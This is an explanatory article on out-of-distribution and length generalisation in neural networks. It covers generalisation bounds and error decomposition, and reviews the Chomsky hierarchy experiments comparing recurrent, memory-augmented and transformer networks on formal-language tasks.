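# Do neural networks generalise out of distribution? The evidence from "Faith and Fate", the Chomsky hierarchy experiments and later tests

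## Generalising from a sample and generalising out of distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Researchers use "generalisation" for two kinds of success on inputs outside that set. Finite-sample generalisation means performing as well on new examples from the training distribution as on the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on inputs from a different distribution, including inputs that training could never have produced. A network can have almost perfect finite-sample generalisation and still fail out of distribution.

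Much of the evidence for that failure comes from tasks with an exact rule, such as adding two numbers, reversing a string, or deciding whether a string holds an even number of ones. Experimenters can generate unlimited examples of these tasks, check every answer, and control precisely how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The inputs usually differ in length or in how their parts are combined. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) defines length generalisation as training on shorter inputs and then handling longer ones. This ability is useful because long training sequences are rare and expensive, and success on longer inputs is a natural test of whether a model has learned the underlying pattern. Compositional generalisation means solving new combinations of parts or steps that each appeared in training.

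### The networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state, a list of numbers that is the only information it carries forward. The same update runs at every step, so the design sets no limit on the length of the input. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps and discards.

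A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes all positions in a sequence in parallel. Positions exchange information through attention. For each position, the network scores the others for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the information at those positions. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a string of 400 symbols passes through the same number of layers as a string of 4.

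Averaging ignores order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each symbol stands in the sequence. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared five settings for their transformers: no encoding, the sine and cosine waves of the original design, and three later schemes. The choice matters for longer inputs because, if each position has its own label, the label for position 41 is new to a network trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols.

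A language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token it writes becomes input to the next prediction. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Writing these steps gives the model more rounds of computation and a place to store partial results.

### What a sample guarantees

An experimenter might produce training strings by picking a length from 1 to 40 at random and flipping a fair coin for each symbol. This procedure defines a training distribution, which gives every possible input a probability. The inputs with a probability above zero are its support. A rule here means a network with fixed parameters. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its expected error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the training distribution wrong. The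 experimenter can compute the training error exactly but can only estimate the expected error, normally by scoring the rule on a separate test set from the same distribution.

Learning theory limits the gap between the two errors on one central assumption, that all examples are independent draws from a single distribution. The standard abbreviation is i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. The simplest result concerns a finite class H of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every rule in H satisfies

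$$\text{expected error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. For one rule fixed in advance, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). But training picks its rule after the data are in, so the guarantee has to cover every rule it might pick. Adding up the failure probabilities of all the rules gives at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this upper limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

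For a class of 2^1000 rules (as many as 1,000 bits can specify), a million examples and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is about 693 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, so the margin is the square root of 697.7/2,000,000, or about 0.0187. With 99% confidence, no rule in the class has an expected error more than about 1.9 percentage points above its training error. For a single rule fixed in advance the margin would be 0.15 points, so allowing a choice among 2^1000 rules adds less than 2 points.

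Enlarging the class raises the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that making the class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to that logarithm. In the example above, the bound would rise from 1.87 to 1.89 points. The paper also gives a sharper bound for a learner that always returns the shortest rule consistent with its data. If the true rule can be described in k bits, the expected error is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.07% for the same numbers.

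The simple bound is useless for real networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a class of up to 2^32,000,000 rules, and with a million examples the formula permits a gap of 333 percentage points. Networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly typically still do well on new examples, and bounds on the whole class cannot explain why. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recount that theorists therefore turned to bounds that depend on the training algorithm or on the particular rule it finds. This research problem is difficult and still open, but it concerns a single distribution, and even a complete solution would not establish how the network behaves outside it.

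### Two rules that no short string can separate

The rule "parity of the whole string" gives whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is even or odd. A second rule, "parity of the first 40 symbols", does the same for only the first 40 symbols. The two rules agree on all of the roughly 2.2 trillion strings of up to 40 symbols, so even a training set containing every one of them with correct labels would not distinguish the rules. Both have zero training error and zero expected error on strings of these lengths. On longer random strings, they disagree whenever the symbols after the 40th contain an odd number of ones, which happens half the time. A network that had learned the second rule would therefore be right only about half the time on those strings.

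This artificial example shows a general problem. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) raises the possibility that an attention layer's parameters can give zero error at the training length and fail at every other length. Statistical guarantees don't rule out such parameters, because the guarantees cover only lengths that training could have produced. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with training lengths up to 16 and a test input of length 100, which is outside the support of the training distribution.

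When several rules fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. Delétang and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which has infinitely many possible continuations. A network's inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one of them, and it comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the distribution of the initial parameters.

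For parity, it is not obvious which rule the bias should favour. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one by one and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. It needs 2 states to compute the parity of the whole string and 81 to compute the parity of the first 40 symbols, because it must also count to 40. If training a recurrent network favours rules with few states, the network should learn the true rule. That argument is harder to make for a transformer with a label for each position, because labels beyond 40 affected no training example, so training did not constrain how the network uses them.

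Reizinger and colleagues tested how inductive bias shapes a network's output where the loss, the quantity that training minimises, does not constrain it. They trained a transformer on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so that the counts match and no a follows a b. They then gave it prompts that already broke the ordering constraint, such as "abaa", and checked whether its completions still balanced the counts. Such prompts have probability zero under the training distribution, so the network's answers to them cannot affect the loss. Averaged over 20 training runs, 43.7% of the completions balanced the counts, against none for an untrained network. The bias of ordinary training evidently carried part of the rule over to impossible prompts, though not reliably. They also trained one model with a helpful extra signal and another with a deliberately harmful one.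 All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the counts, so the extent of this generalisation could not be inferred from the test loss.

The problem also arises when the probability is tiny but not zero. In a second case, Reizinger and colleagues consider in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution with this ability and construct another that is arbitrarily close to it but lacks the ability. The construction changes predictions only on a few long prompts, which are so rare that the loss barely changes. Even if every string has nonzero probability, a low loss is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts well on strings that almost never occur.

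### Bounds that cross from one distribution to another

Learning theory does have results for training on one distribution and testing on another, at the price of an additional term. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule h whose training data come from a source distribution S and whose test inputs come from a target distribution T. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

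$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's expected errors on source and target. The quantity λ is the lowest combined error on the two distributions that any single rule in the class achieves, so it is small if some rule does well on both. Any two rules in the class have some probability of disagreeing on a source input and some probability of disagreeing on a target input. The divergence d(S,T) is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities across all pairs of rules.

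Let S consist of random strings of up to 40 symbols and T of longer ones. The truncated parity rule has a source error of zero, and λ is also zero because the parity of the whole string is correct everywhere. But the divergence is large. The two parity rules never disagree on S and disagree half the time on T, so half the divergence is at least 0.5, and the bound allows the 50% error that the truncated rule makes on T.

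With a richer class, even that limit disappears. Suppose the class contains a rule that answers "odd" for strings longer than 40 symbols and "even" for all others, and another that always answers "even". The two rules agree on every training string but disagree on every longer one. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%. The same problem arises for any class of networks that can detect length. Ben-David and colleagues propose estimating a divergence of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which is easy here if the classifier can measure length.

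A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption that ties long inputs to short ones. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives an example without such an assumption. If short sequences use one set of symbols and long sequences use another, and the switch can come at any length, then no training length is enough.

Natural shifts are often milder. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. The new user's messages differ from the group's, but the two share many words and marks of spam. Image classifiers typically lose something like ten percentage points of accuracy when researchers build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. A classifier's accuracy on the old test set predicts its accuracy on the new one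 fairly well, though harsher shifts can break this relation. The usual result is still a decline of predictable size, whereas a network with the truncated parity rule would fall from 100% to 50% between length 40 and length 41.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

Theorists commonly divide a network's error into three parts. Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021) follow this plan, as does *Approximation, Estimation and Optimization Errors for a Deep Neural Network*. Write R for expected error and R* for the lowest expected error that any function could reach. Let f_H be the best rule in the class, f_n the rule in the class with the lowest training error, and f̂ the rule that training actually returns. Then

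$$R(\hat f) - R^* = \underbrace{R(f_H) - R^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_n) - R(f_H)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error arises when the class of rules being searched lacks the ideal rule. Estimation error arises from choosing a rule using only a finite sample, and optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best fit. Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, gives an example with decision trees, classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests. The best tree available had an error of 0.102. A tree learned from 2,048 examples had an error of 0.146, and one learned from 8,192 examples had an error of 0.121. Estimation and optimisation error together fell from about 0.045 to 0.019. More data could reduce them further, but an error below 0.102 would require a larger class.

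This vocabulary mattered in a short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum with many readers in AI research, beneath a post on why neural networks generalise. One reader's partial answer was that they generalise much less than people think. He recommended *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on language models and multi-step problems, along with *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* and a paper on transformers and recursion. Another reader replied that the post used "generalisation" in the finite-sample sense, for the gap between training and test loss. In that sense, he wrote, a transformer's inability to solve recursive problems would be a failure of approximation. The first reader accepted the correction and reposted his comment under the series' post on approximation.

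The correction is right that the main findings of *Faith and Fate* and *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* do not concern finite-sample generalisation, the gap between training error and test error on a single distribution. But the failures do not fit under approximation error either. All three terms of the split refer to expected error on the training distribution, and all three are zero for a network with the truncated parity rule, because its class contains a rule with no expected error, the sample led to such a rule, and the optimiser reached it. The network still fails at length 41, and none of the three terms covers that failure.

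One could repair the reply by measuring expected error on the long strings instead. The reply would then be correct if and only if no parameter setting computes the rule on those strings. If some setting does, the class contains an accurate rule, but training returned a different one.

Whether a failure is one of approximation depends on the network and the task. Delétang and colleagues, summarising theory up to 2022, report that recurrent networks can in principle recognise every regular language, the class of problems that a finite automaton can solve. Parity belongs to this class, so a recurrent network's failure on longer parity strings need not be a failure of approximation. The same theory placed some regular languages out of reach for transformers, so their failures on those languages may well be failures of approximation. These results depend on their assumptions. Older proofs that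 recurrent networks and transformers can compute any computable function assumed unlimited steps and arbitrary numerical precision, and later work that restricted both found the networks less capable.

Yang and colleagues describe a case where the model class provably contains the right rule but training finds a different one. Their problems are nested computations, such as add(square(double(2)), 1) in arithmetic modulo 10. An ordinary chain-of-thought model writes all its work into one growing text, while a recursive model opens a separate context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back. They prove that a transformer reading the whole text can imitate the recursive model with a constant number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters, so the ordinary model can represent the right rule. It needed more training data than the recursive model but caught up on new examples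 from the training distribution. On problems only modestly longer than those in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones.

They attribute this to shortcuts in the full text. For example, the answer to an inner subproblem may happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data, and copying a visible number is a simpler rule than computing one. The preference for short rules that makes the i.i.d. bound so favourable then also leads the learner to the wrong rule. However, the theory concerns an idealised learner that always finds the shortest consistent rule, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, only loosely resembles it. The experimental results are at least in the predicted direction.

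### Three questions to ask of a failure

Since the standard split has no term for these failures, it is more useful to ask three separate questions of each one.

A network's expressivity is the range of functions it can compute under some setting of its parameters. For length generalisation, a single setting must compute the rule at every length under test. A proof that no such setting exists shows that the architecture cannot represent the rule at all those lengths, under the assumptions of the proof. Even if such a setting exists, training may not find it. *Approximation, Estimation and Optimization Errors for a Deep Neural Network* notes that approximation results typically rely on carefully hand-crafted weights, which gradient descent has difficulty reaching.

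A perfect score on the training distribution cannot show whether training has selected the rule, as the two parities illustrate. The evidence has to come from inputs on which the candidate rules disagree, or from inspecting the network's internal workings. Changes to the positional encoding, data format or architecture can affect which rule training selects without affecting whether the network can represent the intended one. If such a change fixes a failure and leaves expressivity as it was, the network could already represent the rule but training had not selected it.

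A network that has learned the correct rule may still make occasional errors in executing it, and longer inputs give it more chances to do so. Suppose a network tracks the parity of the whole string but flips its running answer by mistake at one symbol in 10,000, independently each time. Its accuracy is 99.6% at length 40, about 95% at length 500 and 68% at length 5,000, levelling off at 50% because two errors cancel out. A network following the truncated rule scores 100% at length 40 and 50% at every greater length. The two networks are nearly indistinguishable at length 40, and both are far from perfect at length 5,000. A test at length 41 would distinguish them, because the first would still score about 99.6% and the second would score 50%.

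## The Chomsky hierarchy experiments

Parity is one of the easiest problems in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed the hierarchy in the 1950s, and it is now standard in computer science. Delétang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used it to test whether the kind of memory built into a network predicts the tasks on which it generalises to longer inputs. The study took 20,910 training runs, and they presented it in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

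### Four levels of memory

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others. The lowest of the hierarchy's four levels consists of the regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognise. One example is the set of strings with an even number of b's.

No finite automaton can recognise the language of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose one has 10 states. Among the 11 strings with 0 to 10 a's, at least two must leave it in the same state, say those with 3 and 7 a's. It then gives the same answer for "three a's, three b's" and "seven a's, three b's", although only the first belongs to the language. A pushdown automaton can recognise the language because it has a stack, a memory that returns only the most recent item placed on it. Fitch and Friederici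 (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, compare it to a stack of cafeteria trays. The machine adds a tray for each a, removes one for each b, and accepts if the trays run out exactly at the end. The languages that pushdown automata can recognise are called context-free.

A stack is not enough to recognise the language of strings made up of a string followed by an exact copy of itself, such as abbabb. Checking the copy requires the stored symbols in their original order, but a stack returns the last symbol first. A linear-bounded automaton can move back and forth along a tape, reading and writing, and the tape's length is proportional to that of the input. It recognises the context-sensitive languages, which include this one.

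A Turing machine has an unlimited tape and recognises the recursively enumerable languages. One example is the set of all computer programs that eventually stop. A Turing machine can recognise this set by running the program it is given and accepting if it stops, but no machine with a bounded tape can recognise it. Each level of the hierarchy contains all the languages of the levels below it. The experiments used tasks from the three lower levels, and at the context-free level they used only tasks that a deterministic stack machine can solve.

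### Why the tasks map strings to strings

Training a network as a recogniser requires strings outside the language as well as inside it, and Delétang and colleagues point out that no general method produces a sufficient finite set of these negative examples. Many earlier experiments trained networks to predict the next symbol instead, but the correct prediction can then depend on the length of the string. For example, in a palindrome (a string that reads the same in both directions) of length 2, only a can follow an opening a, while at length 3, a and b are equally likely. A network with the right probabilities for short palindromes would have the wrong ones for longer palindromes, even if it followed the palindrome rule perfectly.

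The team avoided both problems by choosing tasks in which each input string has exactly one correct output string. The machines that perform such tasks are transducers, automata that also emit symbols, and they can be ranked by memory in the same way. But the original definitions concern yes-or-no recognition, so assigning a level to a task such as sorting takes some interpretation.

The experiments used 15 tasks. Four are regular, including Parity Check, Cycle Navigation and Even Pairs. In Cycle Navigation, the symbols 0, 1 and 2 mean "stay", "step forward" and "step back" on a ring of five places, and the answer is the final place. The question in Even Pairs is whether the neighbouring pairs ab and ba occur an even number of times in total. Each such pair is a switch from one letter to the other, so the answer is yes exactly when the first and last letters match. Four tasks are context-free,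 including Reverse String and arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets. The other seven are context-sensitive, including Duplicate String (write the input twice), Binary Addition, Binary Multiplication and Bucket Sort, which sorts a string of five kinds of symbol.

### Training without a finite-sample gap

Each training step used 128 newly drawn strings of a single length, chosen at random between 1 and 40. A million steps used 128 million strings, or about 3.2 million per length. There are about 1.1 trillion binary strings of length 40, so a network was trained on roughly 3 in every million of them. A network that reliably reversed strings of length 40 was already succeeding on strings it had never been trained on.

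This design leaves almost no difference between error on the training examples and error on new examples of the same lengths. If the network fails at lengths 41 to 500, the cause cannot be too few training examples at the shorter lengths. This inference holds only if the network fits the training lengths well, and on a few tasks, such as taking integer square roots, some networks did not reach perfect accuracy even at those lengths.

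Delétang and colleagues compared five main designs:

- **RNN.** A plain recurrent network with a state of 256 numbers.
- **LSTM.** The gated recurrent network, with a state of the same size.
- **Stack-RNN.** An RNN that controls a stack. At each step it can push an item, pop one or leave the stack alone. Gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, so the network gives each action a weight and the new stack is a weighted mixture of the three outcomes.
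- **Tape-RNN.** An RNN that controls a tape in a similar way. It can write and then stay or move one cell, and it can jump left or right by exactly the length of the input. It also receives extra blank steps in which to work on the tape before it answers.
- **Transformer.** A small one, with five layers and 64 numbers per position, and a choice of five positional encodings.

The experimenters lengthened the stack and the tape for the longer tests. This did not change how the networks chose their actions, because the controller reads only the top of the stack or the current cell of the tape. Every network received the input followed by one empty symbol for each symbol of the required output, and gave its answer at those empty positions. The transformer therefore produced the whole answer in a single pass, with none of its output fed back as input.

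### The scores

The score averages accuracy over all the unseen lengths:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{460}\sum_{\ell=41}^{500} A_\ell$$

A_ℓ is the share of output symbols the network gets right at length ℓ. For each task and network design, Delétang and colleagues reported the best run across ten random initialisations and several training settings, and counted 90% or more as success. Chance accuracy is 50% or 20%, depending on the number of possible output symbols.

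| Task | Level | Chance | RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | regular | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Parity Check | regular | 50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Cycle Navigation | regular | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| Reverse String | context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
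| Arithmetic with brackets | context-free | 20 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Duplicate String | context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary Addition | context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | context-sensitive | 50 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Bucket Sort | context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

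The recurrent networks' results follow the hierarchy fairly well. Of the 15 tasks, the plain RNN solved only the four regular ones. The Stack-RNN also solved three of the four context-free tasks, but none of the seven context-sensitive ones. The Tape-RNN solved everything the Stack-RNN did, plus four context-sensitive tasks.

Some of the exceptions can be explained. The only context-free task that both networks failed was finding the unknown in an equation. The equation's result comes only at the end, so a machine has to keep a separate calculation going for each of the unknown's five possible values. Binary Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, but these networks get only a number proportional to the length. The hierarchy doesn't account for the number of steps because it ranks problems by memory alone.

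The LSTM fits the hierarchy less neatly. It solved the regular tasks and Bucket Sort, a context-sensitive task, but failed every context-free task. Sorting five kinds of symbol requires only a count of each kind, and an LSTM can use parts of its state as counters. In theory, two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so counting might have solved the other tasks too, but training did not find such solutions.

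The hierarchy is a poor guide to which tasks the transformer can solve. The transformer failed three of the four regular tasks and solved one task at the bottom of the hierarchy, Even Pairs, and one at the top, Bucket Sort. Even Pairs depends on only two symbols, and the order of the input doesn't matter in Bucket Sort. Both properties suit a network that compares and averages positions in parallel. The hierarchy ranks machines that read a string in order and update a memory as they go, which a transformer doesn't do.

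A more powerful network sometimes did worse on longer inputs. Delétang and colleagues also tested an LSTM that controls a stack. Its best score on arithmetic with brackets was 61.0%, against 96.1% for the Stack-RNN, and its average over initialisations on Cycle Navigation was 77.7%, against 96.8%. They suspect that the LSTM's ability to count hurts its performance on longer inputs. A controller with a few discrete states behaves the same at every length, whereas a counter reaches values on longer inputs that never occurred in training. If so, the extra expressivity weakened the inductive bias towards the right rule.

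### What the trained networks compute

A perfect score up to length 500 is strong evidence that a network has learned the right rule, but it does not show how the network computes its answers. The team therefore examined the internal states of several networks.

The states of the RNN trained on parity fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read. Two states would be enough, but these four also form a finite automaton that computes parity at any length. The Stack-RNN trained on the same task never pushed anything onto its stack. On Reverse String, it pushed every input symbol until it reached the first empty symbol, then popped until the end, and it did the same on an unseen string of 100 symbols. For arithmetic with brackets, it stored the running result when a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed. Both networks had learned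 the rules for their tasks, and the Stack-RNN's methods for reversal and arithmetic are the standard algorithms for a stack machine.

Some networks that passed the 90% mark still became slightly less accurate as strings grew longer. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to small numerical errors in the states and memory updates, which can accumulate over many steps.

The Tape-RNN was harder to interpret. On Duplicate String, it wrote the input to its tape, jumped back, made a second copy and then read out the result. It could jump by exactly the input length, whereas a general tape machine would have to move back to the start one cell at a time. Part of the Tape-RNN's success at copying may therefore come from an action that suits the task unusually well.

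The most informative inspection was of the transformer on Cycle Navigation, a task it did not solve despite scoring well above chance. The final position on the ring is the number of 1s minus the number of 2s, modulo 5. Some attention heads in the first layer gave equal weight to every occurrence of a given symbol. Because attention weights sum to one, each weight is about 1/N in a string of N symbols, so the head outputs the symbol's frequency instead of its count.

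Suppose a string of length 20 has seven 1s and four 2s. Their frequencies are 0.35 and 0.20, and the difference of 0.15 means 3 steps forward. In a string of 500 symbols, the same difference means 75 steps, which end at the starting place. The network must therefore combine the frequencies with the length, and longer strings require more precision. Changing one symbol moves a frequency by 0.05 at length 20, by 0.025 at length 40 and by 0.002 at length 500. At the longest test length, the network has to separate values 12.5 times closer together than any in training. The team's plots of the last layer match this account. At length 20 the activations form five clear clusters, one per answer, and as the strings grow the clusters drift towards the centre and merge.

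The transformer on Cycle Navigation has learned part of a sensible procedure, which degrades gradually because its intermediate values get closer together, whereas the truncated parity rule changes abruptly at length 41. Whether a fixed transformer could avoid this degradation at every length is a question about expressivity, which later theoretical work examines for parity.

### Positions that training never reached

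Delétang and colleagues attribute most of the transformer's failures to unfamiliar positional encodings beyond length 40. On Reverse String, a two-dimensional projection of the first layer's activations looked much the same at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150.

New positions cannot be the whole explanation. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports the transformer's scores separately for each encoding. A transformer with no positional encoding receives no new position encodings, yet it scored 51.9% on parity, close to chance. On Cycle Navigation it scored 61.9%, the figure in the table, while versions with the usual encodings scored between 23.0% and 37.6%.

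These separate scores also show that no single transformer produced all the results in the transformer column above. Transformers solved Even Pairs and Bucket Sort only with an encoding based on the distance between positions. They did best on Reverse String with ALiBi, which weakens attention in proportion to distance.

For some tasks, the transformer without a positional encoding could not have succeeded with any parameters. Without positional signals, attention treats the identical empty symbols at the end of the input identically, so the network has to write the same letter in every output place. Its best strategy is to repeat the more common letter of the input, which gets 52.8% of the symbols right on random binary strings of lengths 41 to 500. Ruoss and colleagues report exactly 52.8% for this version on Reverse String, Duplicate String and Odds First, a task that moves the symbols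 at odd positions to the front. On Duplicate String and Odds First, 52.8% is also the transformer's best score in the original study, so the small margin above chance on those two tasks is probably not a sign of partial copying.

### A threshold in the training lengths

In a separate experiment, the team varied the maximum training length for the Stack-RNN on Reverse String. The networks failed on longer strings when the maximum was below about 10, but learned a general method for reversing strings when it was higher.

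Delétang and colleagues suggest that the networks in the first case memorise a lookup table. This is plausible because there are only 1,022 binary strings of up to nine symbols, and training draws 128 million examples. Each extra symbol doubles the number of possible strings, so a table soon becomes larger than the push-and-pop routine, whose size stays constant.

The network had the same architecture, and so the same expressivity, on both sides of the threshold. The longer training strings changed which rule training selected. Failure after training on short strings is therefore weak evidence about what the network can represent, and every result raises the question of whether the training range was long enough. A maximum length of 40 was ample for the Stack-RNN on this task, but the experiment does not show that it is enough for the other networks or for harder tasks.

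### How much the scores can bear

The score counts correct symbols, whereas most uses of an algorithm need the whole answer to be right. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026), which uses the same 15 tasks, points out that the two measures are the same when the answer is a single symbol, but that the chance of guessing a whole output sequence is close to zero. A network that gets each symbol right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets only about 0.7% of 500-symbol answers entirely right. The transformer's 91.9% on Bucket Sort is far above the 20% chance level, but it does not show that the transformer sorts long strings correctly.

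Averaging over lengths also hides information. A network that got 40 symbols of every reversed string right and guessed the rest would have an accuracy of 0.5 + 20/ℓ at length ℓ, which averages 60.9% over the test lengths. The LSTM, RNN and transformer scored 60.9%, 62.0% and 62.3% on Reverse String. These scores are consistent with a memory of about 40 symbols and no general rule for reversal, though other patterns of error could give the same averages. Accuracy curves by length are more informative. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, report a transformer that reverses strings of 40 symbols without error but is at chance by length 50.

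Taking the best run is useful because a single success proves that the architecture can represent a rule that works on the tested lengths and that training can reach it. But the best run is a poor estimate of what training usually produces. The Tape-RNN's score on Binary Addition falls from 100% for the best run to 74.3% on average over initialisations, and the transformer's score on Bucket Sort falls from 91.9% to 35.7%. The team also chose the best run by its results on the long strings, which someone who had only short strings could not have done.

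The number of runs per task also varied, from 30 for the plain RNN to 150 for the transformer and 180 for the Tape-RNN. Designs with more settings to try got more runs, and so had more chances to succeed. This makes the transformer's failures more convincing and the Tape-RNN's successes somewhat less so.

Failure by even the best run does not prove that the architecture cannot solve the task because, as Delétang and colleagues acknowledge, some setting of the parameters that their training never found might solve it. A finite automaton with enough states can store any string of bounded length, so the limit of 500 symbols makes all the tasks strictly regular. The plain RNN's state holds 256 numbers, which at 32 bits each could in principle store 8,192 bits, many more than a binary string of 500 symbols needs. The hierarchy rules out a solution for all lengths with a fixed number of states,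 but this does not by itself explain why the RNN fails at length 60.

### The transformer that could duplicate a string

The single-pass format treated all networks alike, but language models don't work that way. A further experiment had each network produce its output one symbol at a time, with each symbol becoming part of the input for the next. The recurrent networks scored about the same as before. A transformer now solved Duplicate String, with its best score rising from 52.8% to 100% and an average of 92.7%. Its score on Binary Addition rose from 54.3% to 69.0%, but its score on Bucket Sort fell from 91.9% to 40.4%.

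Delétang and colleagues propose that an encoding based on relative distance can line up each output symbol with the input symbol it copies because the two are a constant distance apart. They think performance drops on Bucket Sort because each position can attend only to earlier positions, which makes the order of the input matter again.

The paper's conclusion gives duplicating a string as an example of a simple task that transformers cannot solve on longer inputs, but given this result, the claim holds only for the single-pass version. Both versions used the same task and training lengths, so changing how the network produces its answer was enough to raise the score from near chance to perfect.

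Even this version outputs only the answer, with no chain of thought for recording, for example, the parity after each symbol. The comparison fairly tests architectures under one format, but its findings do not apply directly to a language model that can write down intermediate steps.

### Does the hierarchy limit scaling?

Delétang and colleagues argue from these failures that an architecture limited to one level of the hierarchy cannot reach a higher level through any amount of scaling. Scaling laws describe how a network's loss falls as researchers add parameters, data and training. In the main text, the team says only that the results might imply hard limits for scaling, but in an appendix on the subject they state that the hierarchy implies such a limit.

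The appendix tests the idea on the single-pass transformer with a relative positional encoding, using 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 layers and training for 100,000, one million or ten million steps. With ten random initialisations, three learning rates and all 15 tasks, this makes 6,750 runs, almost a third of the study. These were the best scores after ten million steps:

| Task | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers | 25 layers |
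|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 97.5 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Parity Check | 52.0 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Reverse String | 56.5 | 58.7 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| Bucket Sort | 84.3 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 89.5 | 65.1 |

Adding layers or training for longer helped little and often lowered accuracy. On Reverse String, the five-layer network's accuracy fell from 61.6% after 100,000 training steps to 56.5% after ten million.

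On Even Pairs, a five-layer transformer reached 97.5%, while a 20-layer one stayed at 50.1%. The deeper network has the capacity to do better, because it can closely imitate the five-layer one if its other 15 layers leave the data almost unchanged. Its low score evidently came from a failure of training with these settings. Some of the deep networks' other scores near 50% may have the same cause, which would make them evidence about optimisation rather than about what transformers can compute.

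The lack of benefit from more data is not very surprising, because training for ten times as many steps adds only more strings of up to 40 symbols, which still cannot separate the two parity rules. Longer training could still change the learned rule indirectly, for instance if gradient descent slowly drifts towards simpler solutions, and the team did not rule that out. But the experiment increased the amount of data without using longer strings, and it increased depth while keeping the width, positional encoding and output format fixed.

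Changing those fixed choices changed the scores. Producing the answer symbol by symbol solved Duplicate String. Ruoss and colleagues kept the training lengths but drew the position labels at random from a larger range, which raised the best score on Reverse String from 62.3% to 95.1%. A stack machine can solve Reverse String at every length, which a finite automaton cannot do. The transformer gained no stack between the two experiments, so its apparent place in the hierarchy depended partly on how the experimenters numbered the positions.

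The evidence therefore suggests only that, for this transformer trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, more layers and more training on the same lengths do not reliably produce the general rule. Parity is the best candidate for a more fundamental limit. Accuracy on it stayed between 49.9% and 52.0% in all 15 combinations of depth and training time, and random position labels raised it only to 52.6%. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers generalised to longer strings on related tasks based on counts and majorities, but still failed on a version of parity. Even so, repeated failures in training cannot establish whether a transformer is unable to represent the general rule or whether training selects a different one. Answering that requires a mathematical account of which rules a transformer can compute at every length and which of them training favours.

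## Repeating the formal-language tests with other networks and training methods

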